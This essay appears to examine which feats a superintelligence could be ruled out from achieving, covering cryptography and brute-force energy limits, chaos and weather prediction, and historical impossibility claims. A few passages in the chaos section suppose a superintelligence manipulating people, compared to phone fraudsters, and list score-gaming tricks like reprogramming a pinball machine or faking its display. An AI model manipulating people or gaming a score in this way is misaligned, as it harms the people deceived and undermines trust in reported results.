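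In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says his confidence that P differs from NP fell only from 97% to 95% after the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and rose to 96% after the VP result.

Settling whether P equals NP wouldn't tell us much about which particular feats are possible. If P differs from NP, no method is fast on every instance of an NP-hard problem, but some methods may be fast on all the instances anyone cares about. If P equals NP, Fortnow notes that the polynomial-time algorithm for such a problem may still be too slow to ever use.

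### Solved games and unbreakable codes

Tic-tac-toe has only 255,168 possible games, few enough for a computer to check them all, so we can be sure that perfect play ends in a draw, even against a superintelligence. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that draughts is also a draw, although it has about 5 × 10<sup>20</sup> positions. Chess has far too many positions for this, so nobody can rule out that a superintelligence playing White would win every game. The results for tic-tac-toe and draughts assume that the opponent makes no mistakes and wants to win, so a superintelligence might still beat a tired draughts player or bribe one to lose.

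The one-time pad is a code that no amount of computing power can break. The sender and receiver share a secret random key as long as the message and use it only once. To encrypt a word, the sender counts A as 0, B as 1 and so on, then adds each letter of the key to the matching letter of the message, going back to A after Z.

Suppose a spy sends the name of a city where she will meet a colleague, and an eavesdropper intercepts BFXLHO. If the key was QXFKTB, the message is LISBON. If the key was PFUUZL, it is MADRID. There is a key for every six-letter word, and all keys are equally likely, so the eavesdropper knows no more about the meeting place than before, except that its name has six letters. Claude Shannon published a proof of this in 1949. A superintelligence that had intercepted the message would be guessing, like the geniuses in the first section who have to say how many fingers someone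 is holding up behind their back. (Chaotic systems such as the weather limit prediction in another way, by magnifying small gaps in what we know.)

The theorem rules out only reading the message from the encrypted text, and only if people use the pad correctly. In the 1940s Soviet agencies used some key pages twice, which let American codebreakers read parts of thousands of messages. A superintelligence could also steal the key or guess the message from the spy's flight bookings. If it knew that the message was LISBON, it could change the intercepted letters so that they decrypt to MADRID, without knowing the key beforehand.

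### Trying every key

One-time pads are inconvenient because the key has to be as long as all the sender's messages combined. Most encryption uses a short key many times. With enough encrypted text, usually only one key produces a sensible message, so somebody who tried every key would find it. The security of this encryption therefore depends on whether finding the key is feasible.

The strongest version of AES, a widely used cipher, has a 256-bit key, so there are 2<sup>256</sup> possible keys, or about 1.2 × 10<sup>77</sup>. In 1961 the physicist Rolf Landauer argued that erasing one bit of information must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10<sup>−23</sup> joules per kelvin. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, the minimum is 2.9 × 10<sup>−21</sup> joules.

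If a computer erased only one bit for each key it tried, far fewer than any real computer does, the energy for the whole search would be the number of keys times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, or about 3.3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules. The Sun gives out 1.2 × 10<sup>34</sup> joules a year, so the search would use roughly 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years of its output, about two trillion times the age of the universe. On average the right key turns up halfway through, which only halves these figures.

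The result depends enormously on the length of the key:

| Key length | Minimum energy to try every key | Roughly equal to |
|---|---|---|
| 56 bits | 0.0002 joules | Lifting an apple a fifth of a millimetre |
| 128 bits | 10<sup>18</sup> joules | Three days of the world's electricity |
| 192 bits | 1.8 × 10<sup>37</sup> joules | 1,500 years of the Sun's output |
| 256 bits | 3.3 × 10<sup>56</sup> joules | 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> years of the Sun's output |

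Landauer's limit alone doesn't protect a 128-bit key from a superintelligence with perfectly efficient computers, although today's computers would need vastly more energy than the minimum.

Running the 256-bit search in deep space, where the temperature is 2.7 kelvin, would reduce the energy needed to erase each bit by a factor of about 110, but the search would still need more than 10<sup>20</sup> years of sunlight. A better approach is to avoid erasing anything. Charles Bennett showed in 1973 that a computer can do any calculation in reversible steps, by recording its intermediate results and later undoing them. Landauer's limit then sets no minimum energy for the search.

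A reversible computer still needs time. A billion billion machines that each tried a billion billion keys per second would take about 4 × 10<sup>33</sup> years to try them all. A quantum computer running Grover's algorithm could find the key in about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, but it would have to do most of them one after another, which would take about 10<sup>22</sup> years at a billion steps per second.

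The best hope is a flaw in the cipher, which would make it unnecessary to search for the key. In the puzzle ciphers that some newspapers print, each letter of the alphabet stands for another. There are about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup> possible keys, but people solve these puzzles by noticing which letters are common. Nobody has proved that AES has no such weakness, and mathematicians do sometimes find weaknesses in serious encryption, such as the still impractical quantum attack that Aaronson (2026), in *Now It Can Be Told*, credits to an AI. We can therefore be very confident that a superintelligence won't find a random 256-bit key by trying every possibility, but this doesn't show that it can't read the messages.

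### How firm the physics is

Mathematical proofs are the firmest of these limits, but a proof applies to a real system only if the system meets its assumptions. Shannon's theorem that a one-time pad with a random key can't be broken will remain true, but a key that someone believes is random may have a pattern.

Laws of physics are less certain. Popper held that no number of successful tests can prove a law. Landauer's limit has good experimental support. In 2012, Antoine Bérut and colleagues measured the heat released by erasing a single bit and found that it approached the predicted minimum. But the philosopher John Norton disputes the usual arguments for the limit.

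A superintelligence might also exploit gaps in our knowledge of physics. Physicists don't know what dark matter is, and they have no tested theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. A surgeon in 1800 could not have explained how anyone could see a patient's bones without cutting, because nobody had discovered X-rays.

This is a good argument for being careful about ruling out feats merely because we can't see how to do them, but it is much weaker against a thoroughly tested law. New theories usually agree with the old ones wherever the old ones worked. Einstein's theory of gravity changed the predicted rotation of Mercury's orbit by 43 arcseconds (about a hundredth of a degree) per century, and engineers still use Newton's laws to design bridges. X-rays and nuclear reactions both made possible things that had seemed impossible, but neither led to a perpetual motion machine.

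The physicist Sean Carroll argues in *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) that we already know all the particles and forces that matter in everyday life, because experiments would have found any others that affected ordinary matter strongly enough to notice. He may well be right, but knowing the particles and forces doesn't mean knowing everything that someone could build with them. His argument also doesn't rule out unexpected physics under extreme conditions, which a superintelligence might be able to create.

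There is also some astronomical evidence against faster-than-light travel. If it were possible, civilisations from a much larger part of the universe could have reached us by now, and we see no sign that any have. This evidence is weak, because there may be no other civilisations.

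## Chaos limits prediction more than control

The weather is chaotic, meaning that small differences in its starting state quickly become large ones. Jeffrey Heninger and Aysja Johnson argue in a 2023 investigation for AI Impacts that chaos limits what any mind can predict. Theirs is probably the best worked-out attempt to rule something out for a superintelligence, because the limit they derive holds even with unlimited computing power.

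Heninger and Johnson were responding to Pierre-Simon Laplace, who in 1814 imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could therefore calculate the whole future. They reply that nobody has exact data. Instruments have finite precision, theories are reliable only where someone has tested them, and heat and quantum effects make the motion of atoms slightly uncertain. We can usually ignore small errors, but in a chaotic system they grow.

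### Why better measurements buy so little time

While an error in a chaotic system is small, it grows exponentially on average. An error of *e* at the start becomes, after a time *t*, about

*e* × exp(*λt*)

where *λ* measures how fast errors grow in that system. A forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest one the forecaster can tolerate, *D*. Setting the expression equal to *D* and solving for the time gives

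*T* = (1/*λ*) × ln(*D*/*e*)

Useful forecast time grows only with the logarithm of measurement precision. Measuring the initial state a thousand times more precisely adds ln(1000)/*λ*, or about 6.9/*λ*, however precise the measurement already was.

Suppose the error in a storm's predicted position doubles every day, and the forecast is useless once it is wrong by 1,000 kilometres. A forecaster who knows the storm's current position to within a kilometre can make useful forecasts for about ten days ahead. If she knew it to within a metre, she could forecast twenty days ahead, and to within a millimetre, thirty.

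### Twelve bounces of a pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) uses the example of three round disks near the top of a flat, frictionless pinball table. Each disk has a radius *R* of 2 centimetres, and the gaps *L* between them are 5 centimetres. The player wants the ball to keep bouncing between the disks.

Two balls on parallel paths a tiny distance *d* apart hit a disk at slightly different points, where the directions its surface faces differ by an angle of at least *d*/*R*. Reflection doubles this angle, so the balls' outgoing paths differ by at least 2*d*/*R*. The balls travel at least *L* to the next disk, by which time they are at least 2*Ld*/*R* apart. With these measurements, 2*L*/*R* is 5, so each bounce multiplies the error by at least five.

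After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 centimetres, more than the radius of a disk. If one ball would hit the centre of the next disk, the other would miss it completely. The forecast-time formula gives these limits for different starting errors:

| Error in the ball's starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 0.1 millimetres (a thick hair) | 3.3 |
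| 0.1 micrometres (a virus) | 7.6 |
| 0.1 nanometres (an atom) | 11.9 |

Heninger accepts that a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might predict the ball's motion after eight bounces better than we can. But he says predicting more than twelve bounces is impossible in principle, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle prevents anyone from placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom without making its velocity less certain.

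This isn't right for an object as heavy as a pinball. For an 80-gram ball moving at a metre per second, the uncertainty principle would allow a starting error of roughly 10<sup>−17</sup> metres, ten million times smaller than an atom. But correcting the mistake adds only ten bounces, for a total of about 22. The argument still holds and depends little on the exact number, because even a huge improvement in precision adds so few bounces.

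### What they infer about weather and people

Heninger and Johnson think that the weather is fairly predictable for a few days, but that after about ten days simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather at the same place and time of year. They don't say that chaos makes everything about a system unpredictable. Old weather records show how often it rains in Madrid in July, even though nobody can say today whether it will rain there on a particular afternoon next July. A superintelligence might find statistical patterns that we have missed, but in some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably.

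They are less sure about people. They report that single neurons, small networks of neurons and neurons in sense organs can all behave chaotically in some circumstances and non-chaotically in others. They consider it at least partly unsolved whether the brain as a whole is mostly chaotic and whether it magnifies atomic-scale errors until they affect behaviour. They think chaos likely makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable, but they call it only plausible that some human abilities depend on magnified atomic-scale uncertainty. They are more confident in their introduction, where they give predicting the human brain as an example of something with a ceiling.

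If they are right about behaviour, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't always predict their responses. They also suggest that chaos could make copying a brain in software much harder, or even impossible, since a simplified model of each neuron might not be good enough. A commenter on the AI Impacts post at LessWrong replied that this is no reason to expect an AI with human abilities to be difficult to build. Brains reliably do useful things, such as getting people to the Moon, so they must work by principles that software could also use. If a brain uses chaos for anything, a program could use random numbers instead. This seems right, although it doesn't help anyone predict what a particular person will do.

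### Steering a ball nobody can forecast

AI Impacts connects limits on prediction to limits on skill by observing that many skills require predicting what will happen after each possible choice. Heninger goes further and says that nobody can plan a strategy that performs consistently well without predicting what will happen.

But suppose a camera measures the pinball's path to within 0.1 millimetres before every bounce, and a magnet can shift the path by up to a millimetre. After a bounce, the ball is about half a millimetre off course. The magnet uses the camera's measurement to bring the error back to 0.1 millimetres before the next disk. The same equipment would work for a thousand bounces. Forecasting a thousand bounces in advance, without touching the ball, would require knowing its starting position to within about 10<sup>−700</sup> metres.

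This kind of steering still needs information. Control theorists have proved that, for simple unstable systems, a controller must receive information at some minimum rate to keep up with the growing error. If the error grows fivefold with each bounce, the minimum is only about 2.3 bits per bounce.

Engineers already control systems whose behaviour they can't forecast for long. In a long reply to *You can't predict a game of pinball* on LessWrong, a commenter gives the example of the hot, turbulent plasma in experimental fusion reactors, which would disperse within milliseconds if fast control systems did not hold it in place. These control systems work because they react before the plasma has moved far, not because they are especially clever. The commenter argues that speed, accurate prediction and powerful interventions can substitute for one another, so a very fast controller can manage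 with crude forecasts and weak nudges.

The same commenter points out that Heninger's account of professional pinball undermines his conclusion about skill. Heninger says professionals catch the ball with the flippers, aim it up ramps that score points and return it to them, and avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. He treats this as evidence that chaos limits what players can do, but it also shows that they can score very well without predicting the chaotic motion. A later reviewer on the forum accepted his mathematics but rejected the inference about skill.

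The critics are right about pinball, but the reviewer went too far in saying that how hard a system is to predict is unrelated to how hard it is to control. The magnet works only because the controller can predict one bounce ahead. If the camera saw the ball only once every ten bounces, the error would grow about ten-million-fold between corrections, and the magnet would be useless. Control requires reliable predictions only until the next correction, which may be much easier than predicting further ahead.

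A planner can also choose plans that don't depend on the forecast. People who want a dry wedding next June can't find out whether it will rain, but they can hire a marquee. Commenters at LessWrong noted that humans mostly deal with weather this way. One added that people could ask even an AI that only answers questions for plans that avoid predicting the unpredictable. The long reply on pinball applies the same idea, listing ways to get a high score that include paying a professional to play, reprogramming the machine and sticking a false number over the display.

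*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that arguments from chaos tend to prove too much. If the world were too chaotic for a superintelligence to plan in, it would also be too chaotic for humans, yet we do plan. This is a good reply to anyone who concludes from Heninger and Johnson's work that a superintelligence couldn't do much better than we do. That conclusion would require showing that humans have already found nearly all of the world's useful regularities, which nobody has done. The objection doesn't refute Heninger and Johnson themselves, because they never claim that planning is impossible.

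### Losing contact

Steering stops working when the controller can no longer observe the system or act on it. If the camera fails, the pinball will be off course after about three more bounces. One commenter on the AI Impacts post claimed that someone who can influence a chaotic system even slightly can in principle control it as far into the future as they like, given precise enough measurements and models. Another agreed, "but only with ongoing intervention". A superintelligence could choose which village a balloon would land in a month after release if the balloon had a motor and stayed in radio contact, but not if it had no radio or motor.

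Chaos makes a plan less likely to work if the plan requires a long chain of exact events that nobody monitors. Chaos matters much less if the planner can check on progress, or if many different outcomes would serve its purpose.

Other people can also interfere. A commenter observed that a small nudge may achieve nothing if someone nearby reacts faster and keeps undoing it, and that people could make themselves harder to steer by basing some decisions on random numbers. Another commenter doubted that unpredictability would protect people from a superintelligence, because manipulators of ordinary intelligence already succeed all the time. Most of them don't need to predict exactly what their victims will do. A telephone fraudster can call a thousand people, adapt to what each one says, and make a living from the few who believe him. Someone replied that chaos was still mildly reassuring, because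 if human minds are chaotic enough, some time in the countryside might free a person from an AI's influence.

### How far ahead can anyone forecast the weather?

The ten-day figure is about right for a single forecast made with current methods. Meteorologists often score forecasts by the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns of departures from normal, and count them as useful while it is at least 0.6. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that the AI model Pangu-Weather stays above this level for 9.3 days. Current methods can exceed ten days by averaging many forecasts with slightly different starting conditions, which can preserve some skill for up to about 23 days.

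The theoretical limit on weather prediction is usually estimated at about two weeks. This limit is stricter than the pinball formula would imply, because smaller errors grow faster in the atmosphere. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, by Selz and Craig, describes three stages of this growth. First, tiny errors grow extremely quickly in storm clouds and completely change the pattern of clouds within 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread outwards and begin to affect the balanced flow of the surrounding air. After about two weeks, they have grown enough to disrupt even the largest weather patterns.

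If this is right, better measurements eventually stop helping almost entirely. If the first tenfold improvement in the starting data adds four days to a forecast, the second adds two, the third adds one, and so on, all the improvements together will never add more than eight days. With ordinary exponential growth of errors, each improvement would add the same number of days. Selz and Craig call the faster growth the butterfly effect. It isn't what limits forecasts now, and would become the limit only once errors in the starting data had fallen to about a tenth of their current size.

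Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, a neural network trained on decades of past weather, to run forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They compared each forecast with the actual weather and adjusted the starting conditions to reduce the error. They repeated this many times for each starting time, gradually extending the comparison to 14 days. The adjustments were about as large as the typical errors in starting data.

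The adjusted starts reduced the average squared error at ten days by 86%, and even the least successful reduced it by 77%. For 61 of the starting times, Vonich and Hakim used more precise arithmetic and extended the comparison to 32 days, and those forecasts stayed above the 0.6 level for 27.5 days. Vonich and Hakim infer that the atmosphere is probably at least this predictable at large scales, and that small-scale errors may have only a weak effect on large weather systems.

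Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the weather that the forecast is supposed to predict. Vonich and Hakim acknowledge this and claim only that such starting conditions exist. Memorising the answer can't fully explain the result, because the starting conditions contain only about 1.6% as many numbers as the 32 days of weather they had to reproduce. But the method is closer to steering than to forecasting. Small changes at the start have large effects weeks later, so a procedure that is given the answer can use them to guide the model towards it and compensate for the model's own faults. When Vonich and Hakim put the adjusted starting conditions into Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast.

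GraphCast may also be the wrong tool for this question, because it doesn't seem to have a realistic butterfly effect. Selz and Craig cut the usual uncertainty in the starting data to a thousandth and tracked how it grew in six AI models, including GraphCast and Pangu-Weather. None matched a detailed physics simulation. Some showed no early burst of growth. In others the burst came from numerical noise, and for some models it depended on the type of processor. They tested only one starting date, but models with very different designs all failed.

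In *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade*, Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues (2026) studied four models designed to produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread to larger scales over time, as they should, but Chen and colleagues conclude that such models have difficulty reproducing the rapid early growth of errors at small scales. Most of the evidence for this comes from one model, NeuralGCM, because the other three started with errors that were already as large as they could get at a scale of about 400 kilometres.

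Hassanzadeh and colleagues have a plausible explanation for the accurate forecasts and the missing butterfly effect. The training data leave out small, fast processes, so the models learn the average effect of these processes on large weather systems without learning how quickly they magnify errors. In a simplified mathematical model of the atmosphere, the errors of a neural network trained only on the slow variables grew about eight times more slowly than the real ones. A network trained on all the variables reproduced something like the butterfly effect but made much worse forecasts.

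Pangu-Weather, which comes in versions that advance the weather by 24 hours, 6 hours, 3 hours or 1 hour per step, showed a similar pattern. With the one-hour version, the growth of small errors was much more like that in physics simulations, and useful forecasts lasted only 2.0 days instead of 9.3. This comparison is less clean because the one-hour version takes 24 times as many steps as the 24-hour version to cover the same period, so it has more chances to make mistakes.

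In November 2026, Vonich and Hakim became less sure of their earlier result. In *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (2026), they repeated the ten-day exercise for 36 starting times, and this time they also tried adjusting GraphCast itself while leaving the starting conditions unchanged.

| What they adjusted | Reduction in error over ten days |
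|---|---|
| Starting conditions only | 79% |
| The model only | 76% |
| Both | 80% |
| The model, separately for each day | 87% |

Changing the model worked nearly as well as changing the starting conditions, so the improvement is not good evidence that Vonich and Hakim had found the atmosphere's true starting conditions. They then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if these also helped Pangu-Weather. These changes alone reduced GraphCast's error on one standard measure by 31%, down from 79%, while the reduction for Pangu-Weather rose from 14% to 21%. Some of the original correction was therefore probably real. Vonich and Hakim write that the new work "raises uncertainty" about whether their 30-day result shows a longer prediction limit, because they can't separate useful correction from fitting to a known answer.

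The two-week limit is still the better-supported estimate, but it comes from simulations and simplified theory, not a proof. We therefore can't rule out that a superintelligence could make a useful forecast 20 days ahead. However, a detailed forecast for a particular afternoon a year ahead would fail even if the butterfly effect turned out to be unimportant. In GraphCast, small errors double about once a day. At that rate, predicting that afternoon's temperature to within one degree would require starting data accurate to about 10<sup>−110</sup> degrees. We can be confident that a superintelligence couldn't make this forecast, unless it could control the weather.

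## Past claims that something could not be done

People doubt most of the disputed feats because they can't see how anyone could do them, not because a calculation rules them out, as one does for forecasting next year's weather. Those who decline to rule the feats out reply that this is poor evidence, because earlier generations couldn't see how anyone could fly or get power from atoms.

### An air conditioner in the Middle Ages

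In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if we can't hold all its possible strategies in our minds or make sharp predictions about what it can and can't do. Whether an agent is uncontainable depends on the setting. A novice playing against a strong chess program can't foresee its moves, but he knows it won't reach out and upset the board.

In the strong version, the agent knows useful facts that we don't, so we wouldn't recognise its plan as a good one even if we saw it. Yudkowsky imagines someone about a thousand years ago who wants a cooler house. That person could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river, but not a drawing of an air conditioner. An air conditioner compresses a gas, which heats it, lets the heat escape outdoors, then lets the gas expand, which makes it cold enough to cool the room. Someone who doesn't know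 how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, has no reason to think this would work. The inventors of air conditioners were also human, but they knew more physics. Yudkowsky asks why we should be the first generation to know all the laws that matter.

In about 1230 the French artist Villard de Honnecourt drew a wheel with swinging mallets that he hoped would turn forever. Such a wheel is impossible, but his neighbours could not have distinguished his drawing from one of a machine that would work. Not understanding a plan is therefore weak evidence that it will fail and no evidence that it will succeed.

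Yudkowsky accepts some limits, such as that chemistry cannot turn lead into gold and, more tentatively, that faster-than-light travel is impossible. His general claim is fairly cautious: we should assign at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence is uncontainable if it has any more options than a box that only reports whether mathematical statements have proofs.

The reason for this caution is that most real settings are what *Rich domain*, a related page, calls rich. A domain is rich for us if its possibilities are too many and too irregular for us to find all the best strategies by searching, and if we can't easily prove from its known rules that a goal is out of reach. Abstract tic-tac-toe isn't rich, but tic-tac-toe against a real person is richer than abstract chess because the person can cheat.

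An experiment that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described in 2002 shows how hard it is to list every way of achieving a result. They used simulated evolution to design a circuit that would produce a regular oscillating signal. One successful circuit had no oscillator and instead worked as a radio, picking up a signal from a nearby computer. An engineer could have proved that the circuit's parts would never oscillate by themselves and still wrongly predicted its output. In a domain with many possibilities, any list we make may leave out a method that works. But the experiment doesn't show how often such methods exist, and people usually look to history for evidence of that.

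### Clarke's law

The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke turned stories of mistaken experts into a rule of thumb. According to his first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who says that something is possible is almost certainly right, but "when he states that something is impossible, he is very probably wrong". ("Elderly", he joked, means over thirty in physics.)

In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), Clarke divided the mistakes into two kinds. In a failure of nerve, the expert has all the relevant facts but can't accept where they lead. The website Fabius Maximus reprints a chapter in which Clarke discusses this mistake in *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017). In a failure of imagination, the subject of the chapter in Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* (2017), the expert reasons correctly from the known facts but doesn't allow for vital ones that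 are still undiscovered. The medieval householder looking at the air conditioner is in this position.

Clarke also made a much stronger claim, that "anything that is theoretically possible will be achieved in practice" if people want it enough. The condition makes this very hard to test, because whenever a possible technology fails to appear, he could say that people didn't want it enough.

Futility Closet's *Rules of Thumb* (2012) puts Arthur C. Clarke's first law next to a corollary by Isaac Asimov. Asimov wrote that if the public rallies fervently around an idea that distinguished but elderly scientists denounce, the scientists are probably right. Clarke might have benefited from this advice when he defended cold fusion. In 1989 two chemists announced that they had achieved nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Most researchers soon dismissed the claim, and so far they have been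 right. According to Scientific American's *Sir Arthur C. Clarke*, in October 1999, when Clarke was 81, he gently berated the magazine's staff for not taking cold fusion seriously enough, and may even have repeated his first law.

### What the doubters actually said

In September 1901, the astronomer Simon Newcomb argued in *Is the Airship Coming?* that a flying machine able to carry even one man "requires the discovery of some new metal or some new force". Doubling every dimension of a machine multiplies its weight by eight but its wing area by only four, so Newcomb expected the first successful flyer to be built by a watchmaker and to "carry nothing heavier than an insect".

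Newcomb's arithmetic was right, but lift also increases with the square of speed. The larger machine can make up the difference by flying about 1.4 times as fast, if it has a light enough engine. In *Re: Newcomb's paper*, a message to a physics mailing list, Beaty (1999) recalled an analysis that found Newcomb's main mistake was failing to foresee how light petrol engines would be for their power. According to that analysis, even an efficient steam engine would have been enough once his other errors were corrected.

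On 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers flew, Newcomb published a second article and wrote that the extra weight "may well prove an insurmountable obstacle to success". But in a quotation collected by Today in Science History, he also thought it quite likely that the twentieth century would discover natural forces that would let people fly between continents faster than a bird. Clarke quotes a more confident sentence, in which Newcomb calls his demonstration about as complete as any in physics. Beaty dates it to 1906, when the Wrights had been flying for more than two years, though many people still doubted the reports. Even there, Newcomb ruled out only machines made from "known substances, known forms of machinery and known forms of force". He was wrong about those, but he never claimed flight was impossible in principle.

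On 11 September 1933, Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus, told a meeting in Leicester that it was "moonshine" to expect power from "the transformation of the atoms", according to the version from The Times quoted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011). His claim was narrower than people remember, because he was discussing experiments that fired protons at atoms. He was right about this method. A proton that hit a nucleus could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all of them missed, so on average the process lost energy.

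Newspapers differed on the scope of the remark. A version in Today in Science History's *Moonshine Quotes* has "these atoms" instead of "the atoms", which might limit it to the atoms in the experiments. The Ashburton Guardian's *Splitting the Atom* (1933), published in New Zealand two days after the speech, gave a broader version, in which experiments had "proved to be moonshine" the hope that splitting atoms would release their energy.

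Later that year the physicist Leo Szilard, annoyed by the remark, realised that neutrons might sustain a chain reaction, because the nucleus doesn't repel particles with no electric charge. The first reactor started in Chicago in December 1942. The historian John Jenkin thinks Rutherford already suspected neutrons might work, and played down atomic power because he feared a new weapon. Science News' *Atomic Anatomy* also describes this fear. If Jenkin is right, the remark is weak evidence of what Rutherford expected.

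Another favourite quotation comes from Richard van der Riet Woolley, the new Astronomer Royal, who called interplanetary travel "utter bilge" when reporters asked him about it on his arrival in London at the start of 1956. Pharos (1956), a columnist in The Spectator, thought he deserved a medal. Clarke tells the story as a joke against Woolley, since Sputnik went up the next year. But Time's *Utter Bilge?* gives more of the quotation, including "I don't think anybody will ever put up enough money". According to a letter by Mike Dworetsky of University College London, Woolley said that going to the Moon would cost as much as a major war, and he was well aware of the plans to launch small satellites.

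His estimate of the cost was quite good. The Apollo programme cost about $25 billion, and the United States had spent about $30 billion on the Korean War, both unadjusted for inflation. He was wrong about what a government would pay to beat a rival. But twenty years earlier he had made a broader claim in a review for Nature, dismissing the space travel in a book about rockets as "essentially impracticable" because of fundamental difficulties.

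In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote of the stars and planets that "we can never know anything of their chemical or mineralogical structure". In 1859, two years after Comte died, Gustav Kirchhoff identified sodium in the Sun from dark lines in the spectrum of its light. Joseph von Fraunhofer had built a spectroscope and mapped hundreds of these lines about twenty years before Comte wrote, though nobody yet knew how to identify elements from them. Clarke is therefore too generous when he excuses Comte on the grounds that nobody could have imagined the spectroscope.

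In 1926, A. W. Bickerton used physics to argue against flights to the Moon. He calculated that a gram of anything needs about 15,000 calories to escape the Earth's gravity, while a gram of nitroglycerine releases less than 1,500, and concluded that the idea was "basically impossible". Both numbers are about right, but the fuel doesn't have to escape, so ten or more grams of it can send up one gram of cargo. Anyone who would accept a disproof from physics has to check which designs it covers, as well as the physics.

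These men made quite different claims, and grouping them all under "experts said it was impossible" makes the experts look worse than they were. Comte and Bickerton each said something could never happen, Newcomb said what he doubted would need a discovery, and Woolley said in 1956 that nobody would pay for it. Clarke's examples also include Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research and told senators in December 1945 that an accurate 3,000-mile rocket was "impossible for many years". The Soviet Union first flew a rocket over that range in 1957, so whether Bush was wrong depends on whether twelve years counts as "many".

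### Doubts that held up

Experts have also been right about impossibility before anyone could prove it. In 1775 the French Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines, or attempts to square the circle, trisect an angle or double a cube with a ruler and compasses. Physicists didn't establish the conservation of energy until the 1840s, and mathematicians proved the three geometrical tasks impossible in 1837 and 1882.

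Newcomb used the same geometrical problems in his article on airships to show that people can want something for thousands of years and never get it. He rejected the argument "We have seen many wonders, therefore nothing is impossible", especially for "a wonder long sought and never found". His objection was reasonable, but he applied it to aeroplanes, which turned out to be possible.

The principle that no signal can travel faster than light has also survived serious challenges. In 2011 the OPERA team reported that neutrinos had travelled 730 kilometres from CERN to Italy and arrived 60 nanoseconds before light would have. Many physicists said there must be a mistake. The following year the team found a loose fibre-optic cable, and the effect disappeared.

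Many physically possible technologies did not arrive when predicted. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by 2000, including human hibernation for months or years. The economist John Kay notes that we also don't light cities with artificial moons or live in undersea colonies. He adds that automated grocery shops were feasible, but people didn't want them.

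The Japanese government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971. *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011) reports that in 1992 the experts expected an HIV vaccine by 2003 and treatments to prevent the spread of cancer by 2007. Neither had arrived when panels checked in 2009, and the expected date for the cancer treatments had slipped at every survey. Experts can also be far too pessimistic. In a survey just before Dolly the cloned sheep was announced in February 1997, they predicted that cloning livestock from ordinary body cells would take until 2015.

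### Counting only the famous mistakes

Twenty quotations from distinguished scientists who called something impossible shortly before it happened are not enough to judge how much to trust the next such claim. We would also need to know how many such claims scientists have made altogether. Twenty wrong claims would be half of forty, but only 1% of two thousand.

We are also much more likely to hear about the doubts that proved wrong. People repeat the story of an astronomer who doubted aeroplanes because it is funny, but they don't repeat the story of an engineer who correctly doubted undersea colonies. And we already know that the feats in these stories can be done, as the commenter who runs a nanotechnology company pointed out about planes and rockets.

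In an introduction that Arsov (2025) quotes, Clarke guessed that almost all reliable prophets read science fiction, but that at most 1% of science fiction readers would be reliable prophets. Similarly, nearly every great invention may have had a distinguished doubter, even if most of what distinguished people doubt never gets invented.

Bill Gasarch was right about one of the four conjectures about computation. His record seems to be better evidence than a book of quotations because he had written down his reasons two years earlier. But it includes only conjectures that someone had settled by late 2026. If false conjectures are easier to settle than true ones, the score makes his judgement look worse than it is.

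### Forecasts that people have scored

A better method is to choose a set of old predictions without looking at how they turned out, and then check them all. Researchers have done this mainly for predictions that something would happen.

Richard Albright asked eight experts to judge the accuracy of 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast in *The Year 2000*. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that about 45% came true. Kahn and Wiener had said they would probably agree with 90–95% of the forecasts, so they seem to have been very overconfident.

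Kott and Perconti (2018), two researchers at the US Army Research Laboratory, found a much better record. For *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, they extracted 81 forecasts about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of them a novel. Ten Army scientists rated the forecasts they felt qualified to judge, scoring how true each one was from 0 to 1, and the average was 0.76. Kott and Perconti also cite a study of 18 scenarios about mental health care from 1981. Forecasters had said that nine would happen and nine would not, and they were right about 13.

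For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky chose Asimov, Clarke and Robert Heinlein because they were famous for their fiction, not for accurate predictions. He paid the group Arb Research to find and score the predictions in their nonfiction, then looked at the ones that were about at least 30 years ahead.

| Forecasts | How many came true |
|---|---|
| Kahn and Wiener's 100 innovations, 1967 | About 45% |
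| Military technology, 1990s | 76% on average, with partial credit |
| Mental health care, 1981 | 72%, including correct predictions that something would not happen |
| Five Japanese surveys, 1971–1992 | About 70%, at least partly |
| Asimov and Clarke | About half each |
| Heinlein | About 35% |

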